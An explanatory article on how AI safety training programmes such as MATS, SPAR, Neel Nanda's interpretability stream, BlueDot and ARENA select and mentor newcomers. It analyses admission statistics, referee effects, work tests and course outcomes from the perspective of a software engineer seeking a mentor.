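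SPAR also tells applicants that research experience is "always advantageous", though it doesn't require any and says that many successful mentees had none. Mentors also look for particular skills, such as data science, technical writing or fine-tuning (training an existing model further), which people can learn in an ordinary job. SPAR suggests that technical applicants repeat the experiments in a published paper, which they can do alone in their evenings.

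Marta has already done this. Her best chance is probably with a little-known mentor who needs someone to train small models and has a dozen applications to read.

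## MATS: what a large fellowship selects for

Marta could also apply to MATS, where she would work full-time and probably get more of a mentor's attention than on a SPAR project. The programme grew out of Evan Hubinger's attempt in 2021 to mentor more people than he could manage alone. He took 14 graduates of an introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals, while the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran the interviews and logistics. According to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, the participants spent a few months on shared readings, summarised and extended a piece of existing research, and then tried an open problem. Hubinger first met each participant for half an hour a week. Later he halved the group and extended the meetings to an hour, which kept his total at about seven hours a week.

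Hubinger hoped that other researchers would copy the arrangement, and MATS grew mainly by recruiting them as mentors, rather than by finding a way for each mentor to train many more people. For summer 2026, it announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, whereas Hubinger had started with 14. MATS has now moved to three rounds a year, so it will need still more of its mentors' time.

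### What MATS does for mentors

A researcher who wants a junior colleague for the summer normally has to find a salary, a desk and a computing budget, and often arrange a visa. MATS takes care of all this. In summer 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget alone came to $27,000 per fellow, about what AI Safety Camp planned to spend on 11 projects. For winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $19,200 and the computing budget to $24,000.

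MATS also employs research managers, who take over part of the supervision. They meet most fellows and mentors every week and help with research plans, stalled projects and grant applications. MATS lists more than two dozen on its staff page, about one for every four or five fellows in a cohort of 120. Many have doctorates, but few were senior safety researchers before they joined. One was a diplomat, another was an actuary, and a third analysed data for a baseball team. MATS can hire such people without taking anyone away from mentoring.

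When MATS surveyed its mentors about the winter 2023–24 round, the median mentor reported getting about 10% more done because of research management. Even with this help, 95% said that time spent on another fellow would take time away from their own projects.

Mentors apply to take part, and they rank only the applicants they want to work with. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisers, the advisers pick mentors and the mentors pick fellows. Its staff therefore don't have to be experts in every branch of the field, but they also can't order a mentor to accept an applicant the mentor doesn't know.

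More people offer to mentor at MATS than it accepts. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from inside MATS, the acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026. So MATS is short of mentors it trusts, or perhaps of the money to fund fellows for more of them.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The most detailed account of who gets into MATS is *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (10 May 2026), an anonymous set of 31 short studies posted on its own website. It reads like an internal document for the people designing the next round and seems to draw on MATS's application records, but MATS doesn't appear to have acknowledged it publicly. Outsiders can't check its figures against the original data.

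The studies also show signs of haste. *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refers to a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did some of the work. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, in which case the tables are safer to rely on. *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* says that mentors essentially never choose applicants from the bottom of the final pool, but the table beside that claim shows them choosing 19% of the lowest tenth.

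The overall numbers for summer 2026 come from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which counts each person once across all research areas:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, an interview or similar interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
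| Appeared on at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants began with a general form that, according to MATS, took most people one or two hours. A language model then removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and 1,187 people were removed, the most at any stage. Apart from those in Neel Nanda's separate process, most unsuccessful applicants therefore never reached a mentor.

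For experimental research, which MATS calls the empirical track and which 1,683 people chose, the score was a weighted average:

*Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills*

Machine learning engineering counted for 50% of technical skills, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. Research experience counted in full if it was close to the streams the applicant wanted, at 85% if adjacent and at 60% if distant.

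The total runs from 0 to 4. If each part does too, improving by two points in software engineering would raise Marta's total by 0.21, while two more points for directly relevant research would raise it by 1. Half of the score thus depends on research experience that newcomers find hard to get without a mentor, so the chicken-and-egg problem is partly built into the formula before any mentor makes a choice.

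In the last stage, applicants chose streams. Mentors read their applications, often set a work test or held an interview, and ranked the people they wanted. Of the 189 people they ranked, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Applying takes a lot of unpaid work. In an earlier round, an applicant called yeedrag spent 22 hours on a single MATS application, 13 of them on questions for individual streams, and got no offer.

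Applicants can at least apply to many streams. According to *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability streams favour mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI control and oversight favour software engineering and soft skills. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant for autumn 2026 describes being rejected by eight of nine streams and still getting a place. The applicant's research had already led to three papers, but it was in automated planning and mathematics, not AI safety.

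Other parts of the analysis count the last stage differently. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people as reaching it, instead of 804. A1 uses a sample of 791 people who chose the empirical track and applied to at least one stream, but B1 counts only 638 empirical applicants as getting that far. At least part of this difference comes from definitions, since B1 uses the furthest stage recorded for each person and A1 uses whether they listed any streams. These differences make it unsafe to multiply percentages from different studies.

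### Whether applicants need a referee in the field

Each applicant could name two referees. MATS contacts them only if the application gets far enough, and sends a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. This makes the answers easier to compare, though a mentor still won't know how strict an unfamiliar referee is.

If the circle were closed, nearly everyone whom mentors wanted would have a referee they already trusted. *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* allows a rough test, because its author used an AI model to sort referees by where they worked:

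| Referees named | Applicants | Ranked by a stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one at an AI safety organisation | 250 | 49 | 19.6% |
| None at an AI safety organisation | 1,953 | 140 | 7.2% |
| Everyone | 2,203 | 189 | 8.6% |

Applicants with a referee from a safety organisation were nearly three times as likely as other applicants to appear on a stream's ranking. MATS mentors still often choose people without such a referee, who made up 140 of the 189 people ranked (74%).

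Some of those 140 were probably less isolated than the label suggests. A referee who works on AI safety at a university may well count as an academic, and streams ranked 11.3% of the 772 applicants who had a referee in academic AI or machine learning. Others may have worked with a safety researcher but named someone else. Marta's referees, two managers at a payments company, would put her among the applicants with a referee from industry outside AI. That group had the lowest rate, with streams ranking 13 of 296, or 4.4%.

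It is also hard to tell how much of the gap the referees cause. People who have worked at a safety organisation usually have more research to show, and mentors might want them for that reason alone. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose mentors ignore references and rank 30% of applicants with a strong research record and 5% of everyone else. Suppose too that 60% of applicants with a safety referee have a strong record, compared with 9% of those without. Mentors would then rank about 20% of applicants with a safety referee and 7% of those without, almost exactly as in the table.

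Unfinished applications widen the gap too. In B4, 412 people have no classified referee, often because they left the process early, and streams ranked only three of them. Excluding them raises the rate for applicants without a safety referee from 7.2% to 8.9%.

B4 also uses a regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors relate to an outcome, on the 791 empirical applicants who applied to streams. It reports the results as AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Having a safety referee gives an AUC of 0.57 on its own. For a yes-or-no fact like this, that means ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than the rest to have such a referee. All the information about references combined gives 0.63, and the central score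 in A1 gives 0.68 for the same 791 people.

So a small signal remains among applicants who reached the mentors. B4 presents it as what references add beyond other information, but the regression includes only facts about references. It doesn't control for applicants' research records, so confounding could explain the remaining signal. Mentors do see the references at this stage and are unlikely to ignore praise from a colleague, but the data can't show how much it influences them.

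Having a safety referee is only weakly linked to how well fellows do after admission. *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in the previous cohort. Mentors rated fellows with a safety referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the others 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, knowing whether a fellow had a safety referee added nothing to how well the MATS reviewers' scores predicted mentors' ratings.

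### What predicts mentors' ratings

MATS asks mentors to rate each fellow's specialist skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. If selection works well, the things that get people admitted should also predict these ratings.

For several rounds, MATS applicants took a general programming test from a company called CodeSignal. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission and later ratings in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. Applicants with higher scores were clearly more likely to get in, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. Among fellows, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. With 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

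The author recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. For winter 2027, MATS still tells empirical applicants to expect a coding assessment lasting three to five hours, though this may be a different test. MATS also lists an assessment of research taste, which could help people like Marta because they can take it without having published anything. In summer 2026, about half of the 791 applicants took an earlier version. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that this version predicted mentors' choices about as well as the central score did, and that the two scores were almost unrelated. But the people who took it already had higher central scores on average, which makes the comparison less reliable.

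*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measures how much of the variation in mentors' ratings the whole application explains. The scale runs from 0, where the application doesn't help predict the rating, to 1, where it predicts the rating perfectly.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | After adjusting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 57 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 8th | 67 | 0.34 | about 0.23 |
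| 9th | 55 | 0.26 | about 0.12 |

The published summary of these results, "less than 25%", is wrong for two of the three cohorts. The published values are also too high, because with enough facts about a small number of people, some will match the ratings by luck. Nine columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 17% of the variation among 55 fellows. The table's last column applies the standard correction, assuming five facts per person in the seventh cohort and nine in the later two. After the correction, applications still have a moderate link to ratings in the eighth cohort but no measurable link in the seventh.

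Publication record is the steadiest signal in the analysis, and *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* identifies it as the clearest one to keep. This finding rests on two cohorts, because MATS's reviewers didn't score publication record in the seventh. In *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, it also best predicted whether fellows in those two cohorts later published. But as in the example of the hundred applicants, choosing people by their papers misses many strong applicants who have never had a mentor.

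### Why these correlations look so weak

Mentors rated only people whom MATS admitted, which makes almost any test look less predictive than it is, an effect called range restriction. Suppose coding scores would have a correlation of 0.5 with mentors' ratings if MATS admitted everybody. Because MATS mostly takes people with high scores, fellows' scores vary less than applicants' do. If they vary half as much, the correlation among fellows falls to about 0.28. If they vary 30% as much, it falls to 0.17, which would probably not be statistically significant in a study of 60 or 70 people.

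Mentors also make exceptions, which make a test look even less useful than it is. Suppose they mark each applicant out of 10 for coding and out of 10 for ideas, and admit anyone with a total of at least 15. A fellow with 5 for coding must have 10 for ideas, while one with 10 for coding may have only 5 for ideas. If research needs both equally, these two fellows will do about equally well, and coding will seem not to matter. But a rejected applicant with 5 for each would have done worse than either of them.

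A1 shows part of this effect. The central score has an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who applied to streams. The 0.82 is partly automatic, since most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could rank them. *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers an even narrower group, 87 people who completed a five-hour research engineering task for a stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their central scores had almost no correlation with their task results (0.05). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.26, and all 87 had already passed several cuts.

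Medicine has the same difficulty. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students on joint MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research. They found that nothing in the students' applications predicted how they performed or where they later worked, even when comparing only the top and bottom fifths. These researchers too could study only admitted students, so their result doesn't mean that the programmes would have done as well by admitting applicants at random.

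The ratings are imprecise. A fellow who scores well on one of the four qualities usually scores well on all of them, so mentors may be recording a general impression. The average ratings have also changed little. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the sixth to ninth cohorts. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* claims that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability have consistently increased. The averages fit that claim poorly, although mentors who have come to expect more may give a better fellow the same score.

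The coding test may therefore still be useful for ruling out people who can't program well enough, but it seems much less useful for choosing between applicants who can. To check this properly, MATS would have to admit some applicants it would normally reject.

### People who apply again

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Streams ranked 15.2% of them (86 of 567), compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants (102 of 1,633), according to *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Returning applicants made up almost half of everyone ranked.

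The table suggests that mentors favour returning applicants over first-timers, although the author thinks mentors don't see the two groups very differently and that most of the returning applicants' advantage comes from the early stages. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, streams ranked 25.9% of the returning ones and 14.6% of the first-timers. The ratio is smaller than in the full pool, 1.8 instead of 2.4, but still large. The two groups had nearly the same average central score, 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors evidently saw something in returning applicants that the score didn't capture.

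These figures don't show that a second attempt raises anyone's chances from 6% to 15%. People who came close the first time are more likely to try again, and those who have achieved nothing since may not bother. Others have probably done more research in between or learned how to write the application. B8 can't separate these explanations because the form asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they had got.

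Still, an earlier rejection doesn't permanently count against an applicant. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates after numerous attempts. For Marta, what she does in the year between applications matters more than the second application itself. If she spends it on a SPAR project that produces a readable report, her research score should rise and she may gain a referee in the field. She can't infer much about her chances from the figures for returning applicants if she sends the same form again.

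### What fellows leave with

In its 2025 call for applicants, MATS counted more than 115 preprints and said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. By January 2026 the count was more than 160 papers, from over 500 researchers supported since late 2021. In autumn 2026, MATS reported more than 215 publications and said that 75% of alumni from before 2026 were doing such work. The 75% figure includes people who had only recently finished, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that fellows' prospects have worsened.

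*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* is based on a 2024 survey answered by 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. MATS reports that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. These are MATS's own numbers for a heavily selected group, and they don't show how much of this result was due to MATS.

A later survey of 123 alumni, summarised in Part C of the selection analysis, asked how MATS had helped. They mostly credited the people they had met and a stronger CV, more than any skill they had learned. Both MATS surveys, like AI Safety Camp's, included only alumni who chose to reply. But this answer fits the chicken-and-egg problem well, since contacts and a better CV both make existing ability easier to see.

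Publishing papers takes longer than finding a mentor. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, fellows reported that finding a mentor had become much less of an obstacle to a career in AI safety, but more than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle.

MATS addresses this with a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about three-quarters of fellows go on to. To decide who can stay, MATS asks for the mentor's endorsement and has reviewers assess the fellow's work without knowing whose it is. The publication table in C3 appears to count these people separately. In the sixth to eighth cohorts, 115 of the 154 fellows who stayed on (75%) had at least one publication, compared with 55 of the 90 who left (61%). Those who stayed had more time, but MATS had also picked them partly for the quality of their work, so the extension probably accounts for only part of the difference.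 Of 87 fellows in the ninth cohort, only 12 had published anything by the time of the analysis, an estimated six months on.

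## Neel Nanda's stream: admission by research task

Half of MATS's central score depends on research skills, which newcomers mostly show through research they have already done. Neel Nanda runs his own admissions process in parallel with the central one, and applicants do some research as part of it. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, according to MATS, has worked with about 60 of its fellows.

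### From a 12-hour task to a 12-week fellowship

In his August 2025 call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, researching an interpretability problem of their choice. He suggests a long list of problems. Applicants send him a write-up and a short summary, for which he allows up to two more hours. General study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. People who have already done interpretability research can submit that instead, but he holds it to a higher standard.

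About 32 people then join a five-week online phase, with a stipend. For the first three weeks they study part-time, go to talks and try projects of a few days with one another. They spend the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda chooses about eight people, largely on the strength of their sprint projects, to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers in pairs. The latest round with published figures has the same numbers, according to Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

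| Step | People | August 2025 call | Summer 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications due | Anyone | 29 August 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| First decisions | | 16 September | About 12 January 2026 |
| Online phase | About 32 | 29 September to 31 October | 2 February to 6 March |
| Final decisions | | 6 November | Mid-March |
| In-person phase | About 8 | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | 1 June to 21 August |

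In the last phase, Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so four pairs take six hours, or 45 minutes per fellow. He thinks a supervisor can add a lot in this time because research taste takes a long time to acquire but can be applied quickly. A mentor can point out in a few minutes that an experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, and the pair can then spend the week running a better experiment.

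Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. He wants applicants to state a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain clearly what they found. He also looks for technical skill and sceptical, practical judgement, and he prefers problems close to his current interests. He has become pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models and now favours studying their broad behaviour or using interpretability for practical safety work. An applicant who chooses a topic from his older papers could therefore do careful work on a question he no longer finds exciting.

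### One successful application

*My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 application* reproduces a successful entry from December 2025 and the applicant's log. The project concerned sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of signals, each ideally standing for one concept. A signal in one autoencoder sometimes corresponds to two or more in another, and the applicant wanted to know which training documents cause this splitting.

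The applicant first compared all 16,384 signals in one autoencoder to find pairs that might be halves of a single concept. In one pair, automatic descriptions linked one signal to the letter "t" after an apostrophe and the other to negative sentiment, but both responded to words like "can't" and "won't".

A second experiment used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if a particular training document had been given more weight. Out of about 10,000 documents, the applicant compared the 200 most influential for each of 20 signals with the 200 that activated that signal most strongly. The average overlap score of 0.468 corresponds to nearly 130 shared documents, compared with about four expected by chance. But the applicant warned that the test was partly circular, because the strongly activating documents had also helped define what it measured.

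In the third experiment, the applicant looked for documents that pushed pairs of signals together or apart. It covered 50 pairs, half chosen for similarity and half at random. The applicant could make sense of some examples but not others, and found no evidence for the hypothesis being tested. The opening summary is more confident than these results justify.

According to the log of the 20 hours, the applicant asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do the project in one go, and it failed. Making two pieces of software work together then took much of the first six hours. By the ninth hour, the applicant had lost a lot of time on one question before realising that another was more interesting. Looking back, they thought the project was far too complicated and wished they had spent two hours on each of four ideas before choosing one.

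So applicants don't need a clean result to get in, but preparation and equipment help. This applicant already knew the influence-function software and had access to a machine with four powerful AI chips, which many people working at home don't have.

### The results Nanda reports

Nanda reports several encouraging results, but the figures are his own and come from a post meant to attract applicants. Five of his eight fellows in the eighth MATS cohort had little experience with mechanistic interpretability before they started. Halfway through the programme, some of them had helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write faulty code also makes it express extreme views on unrelated subjects.

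People with little experience in one subfield may still have considerable research experience. Nanda lists the backgrounds of 33 people from his four most recent cohorts. Fifteen were master's students, PhD students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs, mostly in machine learning. Seven were undergraduates, and five were former software engineers, like Marta. The rest were three independent researchers, two financial traders and an entrepreneur. Marta can't work out her chances from the list because it doesn't show how many people of each kind applied.

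He also claims that all recent fellows have published a paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference. In a footnote to the same post, he changes this to "almost all" and adds that many of the papers are too recent to have finished peer review. Even this weaker record would be impressive for people who were mostly new to the subfield.

The online phase also helps some people whom Nanda doesn't take further. In the eighth cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors as a result, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. If that phase also had 32 people, 24 were not taken further, so about a fifth of them found another mentor and at least a third got help with a paper. The two groups may overlap.

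Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now leads a team under him at Google DeepMind, has his own MATS stream. According to MATS, he interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take, which gives them another chance at a mentor. Conmy works with Nanda, so he knows what Nanda's praise means. Someone with no calibrated reference in September can therefore have one by November, after Nanda has seen two weeks of their research.

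The anonymous analysis of MATS admissions, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, offers a partial outside check on Nanda's task. It covers 23 of his trainees who also went through the central process for summer 2026. The central score would have cut 14 of them, but eight of those 14 were ranked by at least one stream. Another 892 empirical applicants failed at that stage with no special route past it, such as a very high coding score, and no stream ranked any of them. Nanda's task therefore picked out people the central score would have cut.

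Nanda's own ranking may account for some of the eight, and those would show only that he liked people he had already chosen. Of the 23 trainees, 13 appeared on a ranking. If Nanda ranked only as many people as he had room for, other mentors must have wanted at least five of the 13. But he may have ranked extra people for a waiting list, and the analysis does not yet include ratings of how any of the trainees did as fellows.

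### How ordinary MATS interviews differ

In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for summer 2024 describes the usual process. MATS had rejected the applicant before, and they had wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped. After 12 interviews and five offers, they concluded that a lack of exciting AI safety research had probably held them back more.

By then, the applicant had worked on a test for unlearning and on METR's evaluations of how well models act on their own. Mentors were most interested in these two projects and asked little about the applicant's software engineering. Marta, whose experience is mostly in software engineering, would have had much less to discuss.

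Interviews usually lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Mentors mostly asked for research ideas on a question they planned to study, then pressed the applicant to make those ideas more concrete. This also tests research taste, but a conversation can't show whether the applicant would notice a bug, or drop a bad idea after nine hours of work on it.

The applicant's written answers seemed to matter less than expected. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors and got interviews with only three of them. Another mentor made the applicant an offer even though they hadn't answered that mentor's questions. Their existing record may have counted for more than anything they wrote for the application.

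The ordinary process can also take longer than Nanda's 12-hour task. It took this applicant 31 hours, although they were unusually successful and most people would have had fewer interviews. About 24 of those hours went on follow-up questions and interviews after a mentor had shown interest, whereas Nanda asks everyone to do his task before he has shown any.

### The case against long work tests

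The main drawback of Nanda's method is the unpaid time applicants spend on it. He doesn't give the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate the total. But if 320 people each spent 12 hours applying, they would put in 3,840 hours, as many as eight fellows working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. MATS as a whole had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, so a popular stream could plausibly attract 320.

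Reading the results takes mentor time too. If Nanda spent 15 minutes on each of 320 applications, marking would take 80 hours, slightly more than the 72 hours he spends meeting four pairs over 12 weeks. A short summary at the front of each application probably lets him reject weak ones faster. The stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI has less to mark because it sets its five-hour task only after MATS has screened applicants.

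Nanda replies that he designed the task to be useful whether or not people get in. He considers it a fairly realistic simulation of research, and some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career, though people who felt they had wasted a weekend are less likely to tell him. Still, unsuccessful applicants keep a small piece of research they can improve and publish, which is more than most people get from filling in a long form.

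The time limit only partly protects people who have little free time. Marta could do 12 hours of research over a week or two of evenings, but someone who has just spent three months studying interpretability will get further in those hours. Nanda also publishes advice for people learning research alone, but it helps most if they have time to follow it. The sprint takes more time. Marta would need two weeks off work for only about a one-in-four chance of reaching the in-person phase, and although the stipend helps with the money, her employer would still have to agree to the leave. Nanda admits that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the online phase, and that the competition is stressful for some.

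Marking is also unreliable, and Nanda calls his own assessments "super noisy". Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about proposals. A finished experiment contains more evidence than a proposal, but the marker still has to decide whether the question was worth asking.

Even a noisy test can help a lot. In the earlier example of a hundred applicants, 89.1 had no paper, and 12.5 of those were strong. Suppose the task passes 70% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones. About 8.8 strong applicants and 7.7 weak ones would pass, so 53% of those who passed would be strong, compared with 14% before. If the sprint were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the task's, it would raise that share to 89%. Together, the two stages would still turn away about half of the strong applicants. In practice the errors are probably related, because Nanda judges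 both stages and may make the same mistake twice.

A newer objection is that AI models can now do much of the task, including writing code and drafting the report. MATS bans their use in applications unless a form or work test explicitly allows it, and may disqualify people who break the rule. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, applicants caught misusing AI tools on MATS's research-taste test were labelled "Cheated".

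Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use AI tools, because he wants to know how well they will do as researchers, and they will have the same tools once they start. He supplies a large file of papers, tutorials and code for applicants to load into Google's Gemini model. They remain responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and he rejects documents that read like careless AI output.

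Allowing applicants to use AI is probably the better rule for a task done at home, because a ban would be hard to enforce and so would mostly hold back those who obeyed it. But it leaves Nanda unsure how much of the judgement in a write-up came from the applicant. In December 2025, Claude couldn't do the autoencoder project in one go, so the applicant had to find a way through the bugs and change the question when the first one led nowhere. A better model might have done both, and Nanda would then have learned much less about the applicant from the write-up.

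## Courses and bootcamps: BlueDot and ARENA

Nanda's task favours people who have already studied and practised. Courses can prepare far more people than a fellowship can admit, because most of the teaching doesn't need a senior researcher. Course exercises have known answers, so a teaching assistant who has done one before can often find in minutes why a student's small language model won't train. The next group can use the same exercise. Students learn how models work, write code, meet other newcomers and may leave with a certificate.

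Students get much less practice in research taste, because the course designers have already picked the question and checked that it can be answered. Their teachers also see little that would interest a mentor. Someone who leads a discussion group for six weeks learns who did the reading and who argues well, but not how anyone handles a failed experiment, so they can't say much about a student's research in a reference.

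### BlueDot's discussion groups

BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, according to its *About us* page. Its first course was AI Safety Fundamentals, which Hubinger's original group had taken. BlueDot taught 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had taught more than 10,000 in total by 2026. It has raised $71 million.

The current version for technical people is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists the main research areas it covers, including interpretability, AI control and ways of testing models for dangerous behaviour. It says an "AI safety expert" will lead every discussion, but doesn't specify how much experience that requires.

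Difficulty finding discussion leaders used to limit BlueDot's growth. In 2022, its staff sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking for volunteers. BlueDot later began hiring Teaching Fellows, who work at least half-time and lead five to ten groups each after passing a mock discussion. This meant it could add groups by training more teachers, without asking researchers for more of their time.

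In April 2026, BlueDot Impact said it rejected more than half of applicants to its introductory AGI Strategy course and about 75% of applicants to its governance course. It wants applicants to have a more specific plan than "apply for fellowships", a line it sees in dozens of applications every round.

People in the field complain that few course graduates go on to publish anything. BlueDot tries to address this with a separate project course, which gives priority to graduates of its technical course. Participants spend 25 hours extending a paper, repeating an experiment or improving a research tool, and then publish a write-up, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. In the January 2026 round, Ivan Wiryadi took an existing method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity and tested it in Indonesian. Accuracy fell by only about 1%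 in Indonesian, but by 6–13% when the method moved from artificial training examples to realistic ones, which Wiryadi concluded was the more pressing problem. The code is public, so others can check the result.

The project course also provides a little mentoring. Under its terms for mentors, BlueDot pays $250 for each of four sessions, and each payment covers an hour with the group and about four hours of individual support. In a group of eight, each participant gets about two hours of individual help over the course, whereas a MATS fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week gets 12 hours. But BlueDot pays only about $50 an hour for this help, probably because it doesn't need the field's best-known researchers to provide it.

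BlueDot also pays for some of the computing. By April 2026 it had made 77 "rapid grants" worth just over $50,000. It describes six of them individually, for things like meetups and a start-up, and these total $26,000, so the others averaged about $340 each. Most of the grants paid for computing and access to models. The maximum rapid grant has since risen to $20,000, and larger grants of $20,000 to $200,000 help people leave their jobs. One of these larger grants would help Marta more than another course, since she already knows how to reproduce a paper but has only her evenings for research.

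### Five weeks at ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the engineering side in much more depth. Its curriculum grew out of a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp at Redwood Research, according to an early ARENA report. The eighth round ran full-time in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. On most days participants heard a lecture and worked through programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. They built a version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch and reproduced results from well-known interpretability papers.

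ARENA asked the 26 people who finished to rate their skills out of 10 before and after, and to estimate how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone:

| Week | Topic | Before | After | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | Language models and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
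| 4 | Testing language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | Capstone project and careers advice | – | – | – |

Participants estimated that they covered in four weeks what would have taken them 9.6 weeks alone. Nobody tested them at the end, and they may have overrated what they learned because they had just enjoyed five weeks in London. The size of the gains is uncertain, though it would be surprising if they hadn't improved after a month of these exercises. One participant thought the structure and motivation mattered more than the speed, because they wouldn't have done the studying otherwise.

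The capstone, the part closest to research, lasts one week, and participants also spend that week on careers talks and planning. Several wanted it to be longer. In a week, participants can try an idea, but they rarely have time to find out that it was wrong and recover.

ARENA can also introduce people to possible mentors. It runs in an office shared with safety organisations and other fellowships, and its guest speakers in 2026 included Arthur Conmy, who runs a MATS stream. When asked what they had gained most, participants mentioned skills 18 times and personal connections 12 times. Those connections may lead to a project that produces a calibrated reference, though a conversation alone isn't enough for one.

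For Marta, the difficulty would be getting in. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, up from about 370 for the seventh and 280 for the sixth. Applicants take a coding test and then an interview. ARENA's report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place, but in another it says that ARENA selected 35 people, eight of whom couldn't come. The second number fits better, because 27 people started. On that count, ARENA selected about 6% of applicants, almost the same share as MATS in summer 2026.

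The people who got in weren't beginners either. Twelve of the 26 had a PhD or were working on one, and eight came from AI safety jobs, fellowships or independent research. Only one was working as a software engineer when the programme began, compared with seven in the previous round. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Its exercises don't require a senior mentor, but its roughly 30 places are now about as competitive as those on programmes that provide one.

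### Whether a course helps win a mentor

BlueDot says its graduates have gone on to MATS, SPAR, ARENA and several other programmes, but gives no counts. The anonymous analysis of summer 2026 MATS applications comes closer to a test. One of its studies, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, checks whether each of three things applicants reported predicted a place on a stream's ranking.

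The first was the number of kinds of AI safety activity they had ticked on a list, such as a structured course or a research programme. It predicted almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.525, where 0.5 is no better than chance. How long applicants had been involved was a somewhat better predictor, at 0.597, although only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants gave a usable answer. The best predictor, at 0.646, was a question that asked applicants to order risks from AI and scored them on how close their order was to a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this question and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

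A plain count predicts poorly because it gives the same credit for very different amounts of work. Someone who has spent six months on a research project ticks one box, while someone who has done a weekend event, a reading group and a short course may tick three. The author suggests asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed. Their answers would be more informative, but newcomers struggle to produce that kind of prior work.

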